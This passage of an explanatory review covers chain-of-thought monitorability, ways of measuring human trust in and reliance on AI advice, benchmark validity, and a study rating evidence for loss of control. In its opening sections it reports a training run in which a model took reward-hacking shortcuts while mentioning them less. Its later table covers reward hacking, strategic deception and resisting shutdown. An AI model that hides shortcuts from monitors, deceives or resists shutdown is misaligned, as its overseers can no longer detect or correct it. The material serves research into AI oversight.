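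Even with many samples, nobody can observe whether a hint caused a particular answer, because that depends on what the model would have done without it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) examines this problem. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model gives answer C in 80 of 100 responses with a hint and in 30 of 100 without one. The hint then caused at least 50 of the 80 answers, and possibly as many as 70. The counts don't show which ones, so a monitor may be right to leave some of the 80 unflagged.

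*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) sets a more basic condition, that the reasoning must reveal something about the output that the prompt doesn't. It measures this with I(Z; O | X), the amount by which reading the reasoning Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for someone who already knows the prompt X. A positive value doesn't guarantee that monitoring will work, since a real monitor may overlook the information. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training models to increase this quantity. Monitors then predicted safety-related behaviour better on three benchmarks, which is more persuasive than a rise in I(Z; O | X) alone.

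### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also make a chain of thought less informative, as Google found by accident. Developers penalise reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through an unintended shortcut. During some of Google's training, the penalty also applied to the models' written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

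During the run, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who counted only the hacking terms would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the penalty made open discussion of shortcuts a worse measure of how often the model took them. The model went from mentioning 88.8 per cent of its shortcuts to 63.6 per cent by the end, so its reasoning had become less informative but was still of some use. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, such discussion stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

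Google could detect the silent shortcuts because it had a second measure, based on the solutions themselves.

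## Trust measured by questionnaires and by reliance

Unlike Google, most people who use an AI system have no second measure to check its reasoning against, so they have to decide how far to trust it. Some researchers measure this trust with questionnaires, while others watch whether people follow the system's advice. The two methods often give different results, because people sometimes follow advice from a system they don't trust and reject advice from one they do.

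### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most studies borrow one of two definitions of trust that are older than today's AI systems. In 1995 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who studied trust within organisations, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. In 2004 Lee and See, who studied automation, defined it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) describes Lee and See's definition as the most common in AI research.

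A person can count as trusting a system under one definition but not under another. A driver might expect a self-driving system to handle the motorway well but still refuse to take her hands off the wheel. She has the attitude that Lee and See describe, but not the willingness that Mayer and colleagues require.

Trust is something the user has, while trustworthiness is usually a property of the system. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that some researchers use "trustworthiness" for the system's actual qualities and others for the user's impression of them. Reserving the word for the actual qualities lets researchers ask whether a system deserves the trust it gets.

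Reliance is the observable act of following a system's advice. In an example from *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a physician relies on a medical AI system by accepting its predictions. An observer can't tell from this whether she trusts the system. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) compare such cases to that of a bank customer who doesn't trust an adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Another customer might trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

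Scharowski and colleagues conclude that a study that measures only reliance does not measure trust, which follows if trust is an attitude. But a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors will catch a system's mistakes may care more about the doctors' behavior than their attitudes.

### The twelve-item scale

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89 per cent of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. By far the most popular is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), an earlier technical report for the US Air Force, describes how they built it. Previous questionnaires reflected their designers' theories of trust, and Jian and colleagues wanted to start instead from what people associate with the word "trust".

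The researchers collected 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English described what trust and distrust meant to them, and judged whether each word was related to trust. The researchers added words from these descriptions and dropped most of those that seemed irrelevant or ambiguous. "Assertion", for example, suggested trust to some students and distrust to others. Next, 120 people rated how closely each of the remaining 96 words was related to trust or distrust. In a third study, people were shown pairs of words and rated how similar the two words were. The researchers then used a statistical method to group the words into clusters, and based 12 statements on the clusters for trust in machines. Users rate statements such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system" from 1 to 7.

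Seven of the statements express trust and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues regarded trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension because people rated words close to trust as far from distrust. For trust in machines, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was −.95. But this correlation is across words, so it shows only that the words have opposite meanings. A person can still feel both confident in a system and wary of it.

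Jian and colleagues tested words, but their finished questionnaire consists of statements. Expert reviewers of the scale in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements before publication. They also found no report of a validity test.

The scale begins with all five of its statements of distrust, which might affect how people answer the rest. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, examined whether the questionnaire could bias answers and found that its scores were skewed towards the positive end. A fairly high score may therefore reflect the questionnaire as well as the system.

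Researchers who study AI often change a questionnaire's wording too, for example from "the system is dependable" to "the artificial intelligence is dependable". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter validated questionnaires in this way, and researchers rarely test the new version. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that such changes can easily undo a scale's validation. People may react differently to "artificial intelligence" than to "the system", even if both refer to the same machine.

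Scharowski and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,485 people to test whether the scale measures one thing or two. Participants watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, either automated vehicles or chatbots, and rated their trust. The researchers used factor analysis to check whether answers varied together as they should if every statement measures the same thing. The single dimension that Jian and colleagues proposed fitted the answers poorly. The fit was acceptable only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as separate dimensions, which an earlier study of automation had also found.

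A single score can hide the difference between having no opinion and feeling both very confident and very suspicious. Suppose one person has no opinion and gives every statement a 4, while another strongly agrees with both the trust and the distrust statements and gives them all a 7. To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so the second person's 7s on those statements become 1s. The first person then averages 4 and the second 4.5.

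However, the two dimensions may partly reflect the wording of the statements. All the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive, and some people may agree more readily with one kind than the other. Under Campbell and Fiske's checks, a different method would give stronger evidence for two constructs, for example if distrust scores predicted how often people double-check a system's answers and trust scores did not. Few researchers collect such evidence, since only about 6 per cent of papers on human-AI interaction measure distrust.

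### Following advice and refusing it

In the usual behavioural test, a person answers a question, sees the AI system's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. Researchers had long used this procedure to study how people take advice from one another.

To measure reliance, researchers need the answer a person gave before seeing the advice. If a doctor's final diagnosis matches the system's, she may have followed the advice or already reached the same diagnosis. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only cases in which the person's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. Over-reliance means giving up a right answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer despite right advice.

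The table gives an invented example. One person answered a long series of yes/no questions, and the system disagreed with the person's initial answer in 30 cases.

| First answer | Advice | What the person did | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switched (justified) | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Refused (under-reliance) | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Refused (justified) | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Switched (over-reliance) | 6 |

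Schemmer and colleagues calculate two ratios from such counts:

relative AI reliance = justified switches / chances to switch rightly = 15/20 = 0.75

relative self-reliance = justified refusals / chances to refuse rightly = 4/10 = 0.40

This person usually accepts good advice but also accepts most of the bad advice. Neither ratio is very informative without the other, because someone who always follows the system scores 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance, while someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

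Schemmer and colleagues also compare the person's final answers with what the person and the system would each have achieved alone. In these 30 cases, the person alone would have got 10 right and the system 20. Together they got 19, one fewer than if the person had followed all the advice. The pair can beat the system only if justified refusals outnumber missed chances to switch, and here there were four justified refusals and five missed chances.

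In their own experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI judged half of them correctly. One group saw only the AI's verdict. The other also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted by LIME. With the highlighting, relative AI reliance rose from 30 to 39 per cent, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance fell from 72 to 69 per cent, which could easily be chance.

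Schemmer and colleagues took the 72 per cent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but their figures give little support for this. Without the highlighting, people mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong, switching to right advice 30 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 28 per cent of the time. With the highlighting, the figures were 39 and 31 per cent, a larger but still small gap.

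Other explanations have led people to follow AI advice more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples alongside the advice had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw which features had influenced it. But examples also lowered relative self-reliance by between 1 and 25 per cent compared with no explanation.

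*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave a separate one for each kind of data. Yet people corrected wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. If a system is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise the share of appropriate decisions.

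*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten measured relative AI reliance, nine measured relative self-reliance and thirteen measured over-reliance. The experiments did not all measure over-reliance in the same way, so the rates they report may not be comparable. An older approach counts it as over-reliance when a person starts with a wrong answer, gets the same wrong answer from the system and keeps it. Schemmer and colleagues exclude that case because the system only confirmed what the person already thought.

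Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did, may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. People who have committed themselves to an answer may be reluctant to give it up, which Schemmer and colleagues suggest as a reason their participants switched so rarely. In everyday use, people often see the advice before they have formed a view.

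Both ratios also require a right answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may not have one. Researchers can still record whether someone follows a chatbot's advice about leaving a job, but they can't classify that decision as justified or unjustified.

### The wrong amount or the wrong cases

Suppose a doctor follows advice that is 90 per cent likely to be right instead of her own diagnosis, which is much less likely to be right, and the advice turns out to be wrong. She made a good decision, but Schemmer's ratios count it as over-reliance because they score each decision by its outcome. They also give all such mistakes equal weight, whether the advice was obviously worse than her own judgement or about equally good.

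*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that avoids both problems. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own. It compares this level with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how likely each recommendation is to be right, and always picks the option with the higher expected payoff. A person over-relies if their reliance level is higher than the ideal one. Over-reliance here describes a person's overall rate of following the AI, whereas Schemmer and colleagues use the term for a single mistake.

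Someone can follow the AI as often as they should but still do badly because they follow it in the wrong cases. To separate errors in how often people follow the AI from errors in when they follow it, Guo and colleagues add another ideal decision-maker, who must follow the AI as often as the real person did but can choose in which cases. The person in the invented example followed the AI in 15 + 6 = 21 of the 30 cases. The table is simplified by assuming that the available information is enough to determine the right decision in every case.

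| Decision-maker | Right answers out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the better adviser, here the AI (R₀) | 20 |
| The person (B) | 19 |
| Ideal, but must follow the AI 21 times (Rᵐ) | 29 |
| Ideal and free to choose (R) | 30 |

Guo and colleagues divide the person's shortfall into two parts, both measured against the most that good judgement could add to the better adviser's score:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀) = 1/10 = 0.1

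discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀) = 10/10 = 1.0

The person followed the AI about as often as they should have, 21 times instead of 20. Nearly all the loss came from failing to tell good advice from bad. Someone who followed the AI in 21 randomly chosen cases would get 17 right on average, only two fewer than this person.

The two losses need different remedies. A warning that the AI makes mistakes might help someone who accepts its answers too often, but it won't help someone who can't tell which ones are wrong.

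In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations didn't improve people's results, and suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest designing explanations that help people spot where the AI is likely to fail, instead of ones meant to raise or lower trust in general.

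They found a different problem in a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting them. Such an experiment can show whether people defer to a better judge, but it can hardly test how well they decide when to defer. Lai and Tan also used the rate at which people accepted the AI's advice as a measure of trust.

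The method also has limits. Researchers have to estimate how well an ideal decision-maker could do, which is difficult when every case is different. Guo and colleagues mainly used a generous estimate, similar to the assumption in the table, and checked that a more cautious one led to the same conclusions. Their ideal decision-maker must also choose between the person's first answer and the AI's, so the comparison doesn't account for someone who reads the advice and thinks of a better third answer.

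### When attitudes and behaviour diverge

Few experiments measure both trust and reliance well enough to compare them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at .425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations, so the scores accounted for about 18 per cent (.425 squared) of the variation in behaviour. The researchers took the questionnaire to measure "subjective reliance", although it came from earlier work on trust, so even people who use the same questions don't always agree on what they measure.

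People with lower trust scores made more use of the evidence behind the AI's claims. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A developer who tried only to raise trust scores might therefore discourage useful checking.

Schemmer and colleagues also asked their participants about trust, with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". Participants who reported more trust accepted more of the right advice and rejected less of the wrong advice, but both effects were small. Average trust was almost the same with highlighted words (4.40 out of 7) as without them (4.45), so a researcher who had used only the questionnaire would have missed the change in how often people accepted right advice. Stated confidence also did not match behaviour in the apartment-price experiment.

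One reason for such differences is that, as Raees and Papangelis note, people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust highly. A clerk whose employer requires a scoring program will follow it whatever the clerk thinks of it. A radiologist with a long queue of scans may accept a system's readings because there is no time to check them, even though they would rate the system poorly on a questionnaire.

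Checking advice also takes effort, and people weigh that effort against the consequences of a mistake. Raees and Papangelis contrast an AI-drafted email to one's boss, which is worth reading carefully, with an AI's judgement of whether a tweet is positive or negative. Someone who accepts the tweet judgement without checking it may not care whether it is right, and may have little trust in the system. Low stakes are common in experiments. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used lay people or crowd workers, and nearly half gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise. In the hotel-review experiment, a correct answer earned 12 cents on top of a base payment of €5.83.

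Reliance also depends on the difficulty of the task and the user's self-confidence. People who know little about a subject tend to rely more on an AI system as the task gets harder, so two people with the same opinion of the system may use it very differently.

Even without these influences, a person's general attitude to a system could not match their behaviour perfectly, because relying on it well means following its advice in some cases and not in others. Someone who could always spot wrong advice would follow the system exactly as often as it was right, whether or not they admired it. A trust score is therefore a poor substitute for a test of reliance. It is still useful for other questions, such as why people avoid a system they have never tried, where there is no reliance to observe.

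### Warranted trust

A company can increase trust in a chatbot by giving it a friendlier voice, without improving its answers. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, set out to distinguish this kind of trust from trust that a system has earned.

Some researchers define trust in relation to a "contract", meaning something a person trusts the system to do. One contract might be that a credit-scoring model predicts defaults accurately, and another that it doesn't discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the model to keep the contract if they believe it can and accept the risk that it won't. A loan officer may therefore trust a model's accuracy but distrust its fairness, and a single trust score wouldn't show the difference.

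Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If a user trusts an accurate model because of its polished interface, the model is trustworthy but the trust is unwarranted, because it would be just as strong if the model were inaccurate. Distrust can also be warranted, when a model's failings cause it, and they consider warranted distrust a good outcome.

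Under this definition, researchers can test how much of people's trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. The more the trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

This is clearly better than asking people once how much they trust a system, but it tests whether trust responds to quality, not whether the level of trust is right. Suppose a user expects one model to be right 95 per cent of the time and a worse model 90 per cent, when the true figures are 80 and 75. The user's trust falls by the right amount but is 15 points too high in both cases. Comparing expected with actual accuracy would reveal this. Users also need a chance to notice the change in quality. If a model gets worse only on rare cases that a user never sees, their unchanged trust reflects the evidence they had more than how they formed their opinion.

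Warranted trust can come from two sources. People may see how a system reasons and find that this matches their idea of good reasoning, the kind of evidence Queloz and Beckmann's doctor wanted about her diagnosis. Or they may know that the system has done well on tests that resemble the cases they care about. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues point out that in the second case people are really trusting the tests.

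They also insist that trust requires risk. Asking users about trust measures nothing of interest if a wrong answer would do no harm or if they already know the right one. They examined seven collections of texts that researchers use to study explanations, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and enough potential harm for it to make sense to ask about trust. By that standard, many experiments on trust in AI hardly measure it, including those that offer participants a few cents for spotting a fake review.

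### Whether machines can be trusted

Some philosophers think no experiment measures trust in AI, because there is no such thing. Their argument goes back to Annette Baier, who wrote in 1986 that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". A person who relies on a stool will be annoyed if it collapses, but the stool hasn't betrayed them.

In *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues (2025) argue that people should speak of relying on AI and keep the word "trust" for the designers, developers and companies behind it. Under the definition they describe as the most widely accepted in philosophy, trusting someone means relying on them to be both competent and willing to do something, and taking a risk in doing so. People also expect those they trust to answer for their conduct. An AI system can be competent, but it can't be willing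 because it has no will. When it fails, people may be disappointed, but it has not broken a moral commitment.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues reply that people attribute intentions to AI but not to stools, and can feel betrayed when AI fails them. "Reliance" is therefore the wrong word for their attitude, even though the systems are only tools. On this view, a user can trust an AI system whenever they see it as having intentions, so one person might trust a chatbot while another merely relies on it.

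The reply shows that psychologists have a real attitude to study, but not that the attitude is appropriate, so Baier's followers can accept the whole reply. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to talk to ELIZA in private, but ELIZA could not intend to keep her secrets. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues themselves say that AI has no real intent, so they define trustworthiness by a model's capabilities rather than its motives.

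A better reply is that other definitions of trust are useful too. Lee and See's definition requires an expectation of help under uncertainty, but not goodwill. Scharowski and colleagues chose it partly because it applies to many kinds of machine. People can trust an AI system under this definition but not under Baier's, so the two sides can disagree about whether people trust AI while agreeing on all the facts about the system and its users.

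The definition still matters, because a word that suggests goodwill may lead people to expect it. Someone who "trusts" a chatbot run by an advertising company may forget to ask what the company wants. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues' advice reminds people to ask, and it makes clear who should answer for a failure. A language model will produce a justification on request, but the justification may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and nobody can hold the model responsible for it.

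The dispute also affects what the questionnaires measure. Schemmer and colleagues used the statement "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind", and Jian's scale has users rate whether the system is deceptive. A user who thinks that a program has no intentions might reject both statements, however well the program works. Differences in scores would then partly reflect how far people think of machines as persons. This is construct-irrelevant variance if the researcher wants to know whether people expect good advice.

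Körber's 19-item scale, reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), includes the statements "The system works reliably" and "The developers are trustworthy". Researchers who report the answers to such statements separately can study confidence in a machine and trust in its makers without first deciding whether the machine itself can be trusted.

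## How AI benchmarks define what they measure

Most researchers who measure trust in AI start from one of two published definitions, but those who build benchmarks for a language model's reasoning or safety have no standard definitions to use. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark builders supply their own.

The review started from 46,114 articles published up to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened the titles and abstracts and discarded articles that didn't seem to introduce a new benchmark, which left 522. In a trial on 50 articles, it wrongly discarded one of the nine that a person would have kept. 29 experts then reviewed the 522 by hand and kept 445. The selection leaves out benchmarks that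 companies release without peer review.

For each article, an expert answered a fixed questionnaire about the construct being measured, the task used as a proxy for it, the scoring rule and the article's claims. In the GSM8K benchmark, for example, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve primary-school word problems, and the score is the share of answers that match the answer key.

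| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defined the construct | 78.2% |
| Used a disputed definition | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Argued or showed that the benchmark measures the construct | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Took all the questions from whatever data was easiest to get | 12.3% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

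The lack of statistics in benchmark reports matters because small differences between models' scores are often due to chance. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a score of 80 per cent has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so a model that scores 83 per cent may be no better.

The figures on definitions are less solid than they look. A second expert independently coded a sample of 46 articles, and the two experts agreed on whether an article defined its construct only 54 per cent of the time. Bean and colleagues correct such figures for chance with

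κ = (P − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k),

where P is the rate of agreement and k is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, κ comes to 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people who answered at random, each saying yes 78 per cent of the time, would have agreed more often, about 66 per cent of the time. The experts did little better on whether a definition was disputed or whether the authors had justified their benchmark, though they agreed 80 per cent of the time on whether there was a comparison with people. The paper's appendix also lists more answers of "contested" (225) than "widely agreed" (203), the reverse of the main text. "About half" is as precise as anyone should be about disputed definitions, and the reviewers evidently needed a clearer definition of "defined".

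### Eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations and tried them out on GSM8K.

| Recommendation | Applied to GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the construct | The authors mention both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Someone should label how much of each a question needs. |
| Measure only the construct | Slips in arithmetic cost marks. Models could give a formula for a computer to work out. |
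| Choose representative questions | The question writers worked from varied prompts, but reworded versions would make the test sturdier. |
| Explain the limits of reused data | The authors wrote all the questions from scratch, so this doesn't arise. |
| Prepare for leaks into training data | The authors should have kept some questions back. Models later did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind. |
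| Compare models statistically | The authors ran the models several times and reported the spread. |
| Analyse the errors | The authors didn't, but other researchers later did and used the results to improve models. |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | The authors should have discussed how school maths relates to logical reasoning in general. |

Researchers conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of primary-school maths, but they are more cautious about reading its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. How well a score supports a claim therefore depends partly on how broad the claim is.

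### From a broad concept to a score

These recommendations draw on methods that social scientists use to measure things like poverty and political ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) introduced many computer scientists to these methods. Jacobs and Wallach argue that much of the harm people attribute to unfair algorithms comes from a mismatch between a construct and how it is measured. For example, risk scores in American courts are meant to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but one widely used system, COMPAS, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and arrests also depend on where the police look.

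Even income is harder to measure than it seems. Britain's Universal Credit system added up a claimant's wages over monthly periods counted from the date the person applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits.

Fairness is a disputed construct, and Jacobs and Wallach think that many arguments about the right formula for it are really arguments about values. Comparing formulas won't settle a disagreement about what fairness requires, and putting the argument in mathematical terms excludes most of the people the algorithm affects.

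Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a scheme from political science for generative AI. The scheme separates four things researchers tend to conflate: the broad concept, an explicit definition, the measuring instrument and the scores. Their main example is text that demeans social groups.

1. **The broad concept.** "Demeaning" covers many kinds of remark about any number of groups, and people disagree about which ones count.
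2. **The explicit definition.** The researchers choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then list patterns that a reader can find in a text, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. The score for a text is the number of times these patterns occur, so a reply with one comparison to animals and two to a disease scores 3.
3. **The instrument.** Someone has to do the counting. Linguists know the patterns, members of the groups may notice things that others miss, and online workers are cheap but need more training. They all need written guidelines, with examples and counterexamples.
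4. **The scores.** The researchers decide which of the system's replies to sample, and the readers count the patterns in them.

Separating the definition from the instrument makes faults easier to locate. A colleague might notice that the list of patterns leaves out slurs, and people with disabilities might object that it leaves out calling them "inspirational". Both are faults in the definition, which people can point out without knowing how to program. A bug that drops one pattern from the total is a fault in the instrument.

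Other checks compare scores. A trained classifier that uses the same definition should score replies much as the human readers do. The scores should also differ from those for text that is merely hostile, as Campbell and Fiske's second check requires. If demeaning replies are known to provoke complaints, replies with high scores should draw more of them. Wallach and colleagues also ask how people will use the scores. A company that blocked every high-scoring reply might block help for a disabled person who wanted to write about being insulted.

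Many benchmark builders turn a concept into a test without first defining it in detail. For StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular tests for stereotypes, online workers received only a general definition of a stereotype. They had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as one, and they may have decided differently from one another.

### Scoring the evidence on loss of control

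In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of properties that might let an AI system escape human control. They define loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess this risk.

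Three of the researchers marked each study on three questions: whether it measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They could choose "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments in all.

The researchers used fixed rules to turn each study's marks into a verdict. A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". If a study had no "insufficient" marks and mostly "caution", the property was rated "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what the study had found. If the marks were mostly "reasonable", the rating was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The researchers used further rules to combine the studies of each property, and they estimated what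 stricter and more generous markers would have concluded.

| Property | Assessments | Strict | Published | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making working copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from correct training) | 1 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
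| Persuasion | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when people are testing it) | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

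In the table, "weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence about a risk, and does not mean that the risk is unlikely. No study received a "reasonable" rating for whether its results hold outside the experiment. Perhaps none ever will for the most dangerous properties, because a realistic test of whether a model can escape would have to give it an opportunity to do so.

The verdict on situational awareness is the least certain. Three studies counted against the property and two in favour, while a sixth was too weak to count. Under the rules, a property is "speculative" when the numbers on each side are roughly equal, and three against two is close. The evidence also comes only from models available up to mid-2025, so the verdict does not cover current ones.

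Uuk and colleagues admit that nobody has validated their rules, because that would require an independent standard for how plausible loss of control is. The rules are therefore an operational definition of plausibility, with the usual weaknesses of such definitions, but they let a critic dispute a particular mark and work out how the verdict would change.

### Ignorance or convenience

Few people who build benchmarks use this remedy, even though it has been available for decades. Jacobs and Wallach attribute this to computer scientists not traditionally learning about measurement. Training is therefore the obvious answer. *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (Gautam, 2026) describes a seminar in which students question how researchers define and measure terms such as "interpretability" and "reasoning".

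*AI Operationalism*, by the philosopher Alexander Mussgnug, argues that ignorance doesn't fully explain why researchers treat a concept and its measure as the same thing. Doing so can also be useful to them, because it makes a convenient measure look relevant. His main case is a 2015 study by Blumenstock and colleagues, who used mobile phone records to estimate wealth in Rwanda. They phoned about 900 subscribers, asked what they owned, and combined the answers into an index based on one from the Demographic and Health Survey, a household survey run in many developing countries. They then trained a model to predict a person's index from their phone records. The predictions, averaged by district, correlated at .916 with the survey's own results.

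The study's title nevertheless describes it as predicting "poverty and wealth", and the article barely discusses the index. Mussgnug points out that development agencies seldom use this index to make policy, partly because it isn't comparable between countries or over time. The index also suits the study's purpose badly. Phone records are attractive because they could give governments frequent updates, but the index depends on possessions such as a house, a car or a television, which change slowly. A family that loses its income this month will probably still own its television. Researchers like the index because the data are free and because models predict it more accurately than they predict income or spending. By calling the index "poverty", they can present their work as useful to governments without showing that it is.

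Mussgnug offers two reasons to doubt that ignorance explains why researchers equate poverty with a measure of it. They do this more often with convenient measures than with established ones that experts designed carefully. And someone who knew nothing about theories of poverty could still write "predicting the wealth index".

Neither reason is conclusive. Mussgnug gives examples of the pattern but no count, and researchers who choose a better measure may be better trained. People also use shorthand without any strategy, such as saying that a thermometer shows how hot it is. But shorthand does not explain why Blumenstock and colleagues also left the index's limitations out of their long supplementary material. Mussgnug doesn't accuse anyone of deliberate deception, and his account is compatible with the usual one. If he is right, though, training alone won't be enough, because researchers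 who learn the difference between poverty and an index will still have a reason to write as if they were the same. Reviewers and funders would have to ask researchers to justify their measures.

### Power, values and borrowed methods

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) see benchmarks as instruments of power. Drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, they argue that benchmarks contribute to four kinds of oppression. Researchers everywhere work to raise scores, but rich companies get most of the benefit (exploitation). People who lack large computers or work on less widely used languages get little recognition (marginalisation). Users have to accept scores they can't check (powerlessness), and one culture's standards are treated as neutral (cultural imperialism).

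Better measurement would fix some of the problems they cite as evidence. Kraft and other colleagues had examined 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several asked disproportionately about men and Western places. A general-knowledge test with that fault covers too little of what it is meant to measure, and checking its questions would reveal this.

Some faults in benchmarking call for independent testing because better definitions would not prevent them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and then advertised its o3 model's score on it. The two organisations kept their partnership secret until o3's announcement, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Meta used different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks, which its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, described as fudging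 the results "a little bit".

Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public about human-like AI and keep outsiders away. Models have made real progress in mathematics and programming, where people can check the results without a benchmark. Bean and colleagues' experts also judged, in 96 per cent of their answers, that a benchmark's authors had kept their claims within the scope of their definition. Much of the exaggeration may therefore come later, in advertising and news reports.

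Borrowing validation methods from social science can also cause problems, because developers may adopt that one duty of social scientists and ignore the rest. Developers of AI for schools increasingly validate their measures, but they often run only the statistical checks and skip harder questions, such as what counts as learning in a particular classroom. A school can also do harm with a well-validated score, for instance by using it to keep pupils under surveillance. Someone who builds a model to predict how much pupils learn is arguably already doing educational research, and so has the same duties as other educational researchers, including respect for pupils' privacy and teachers' judgement.

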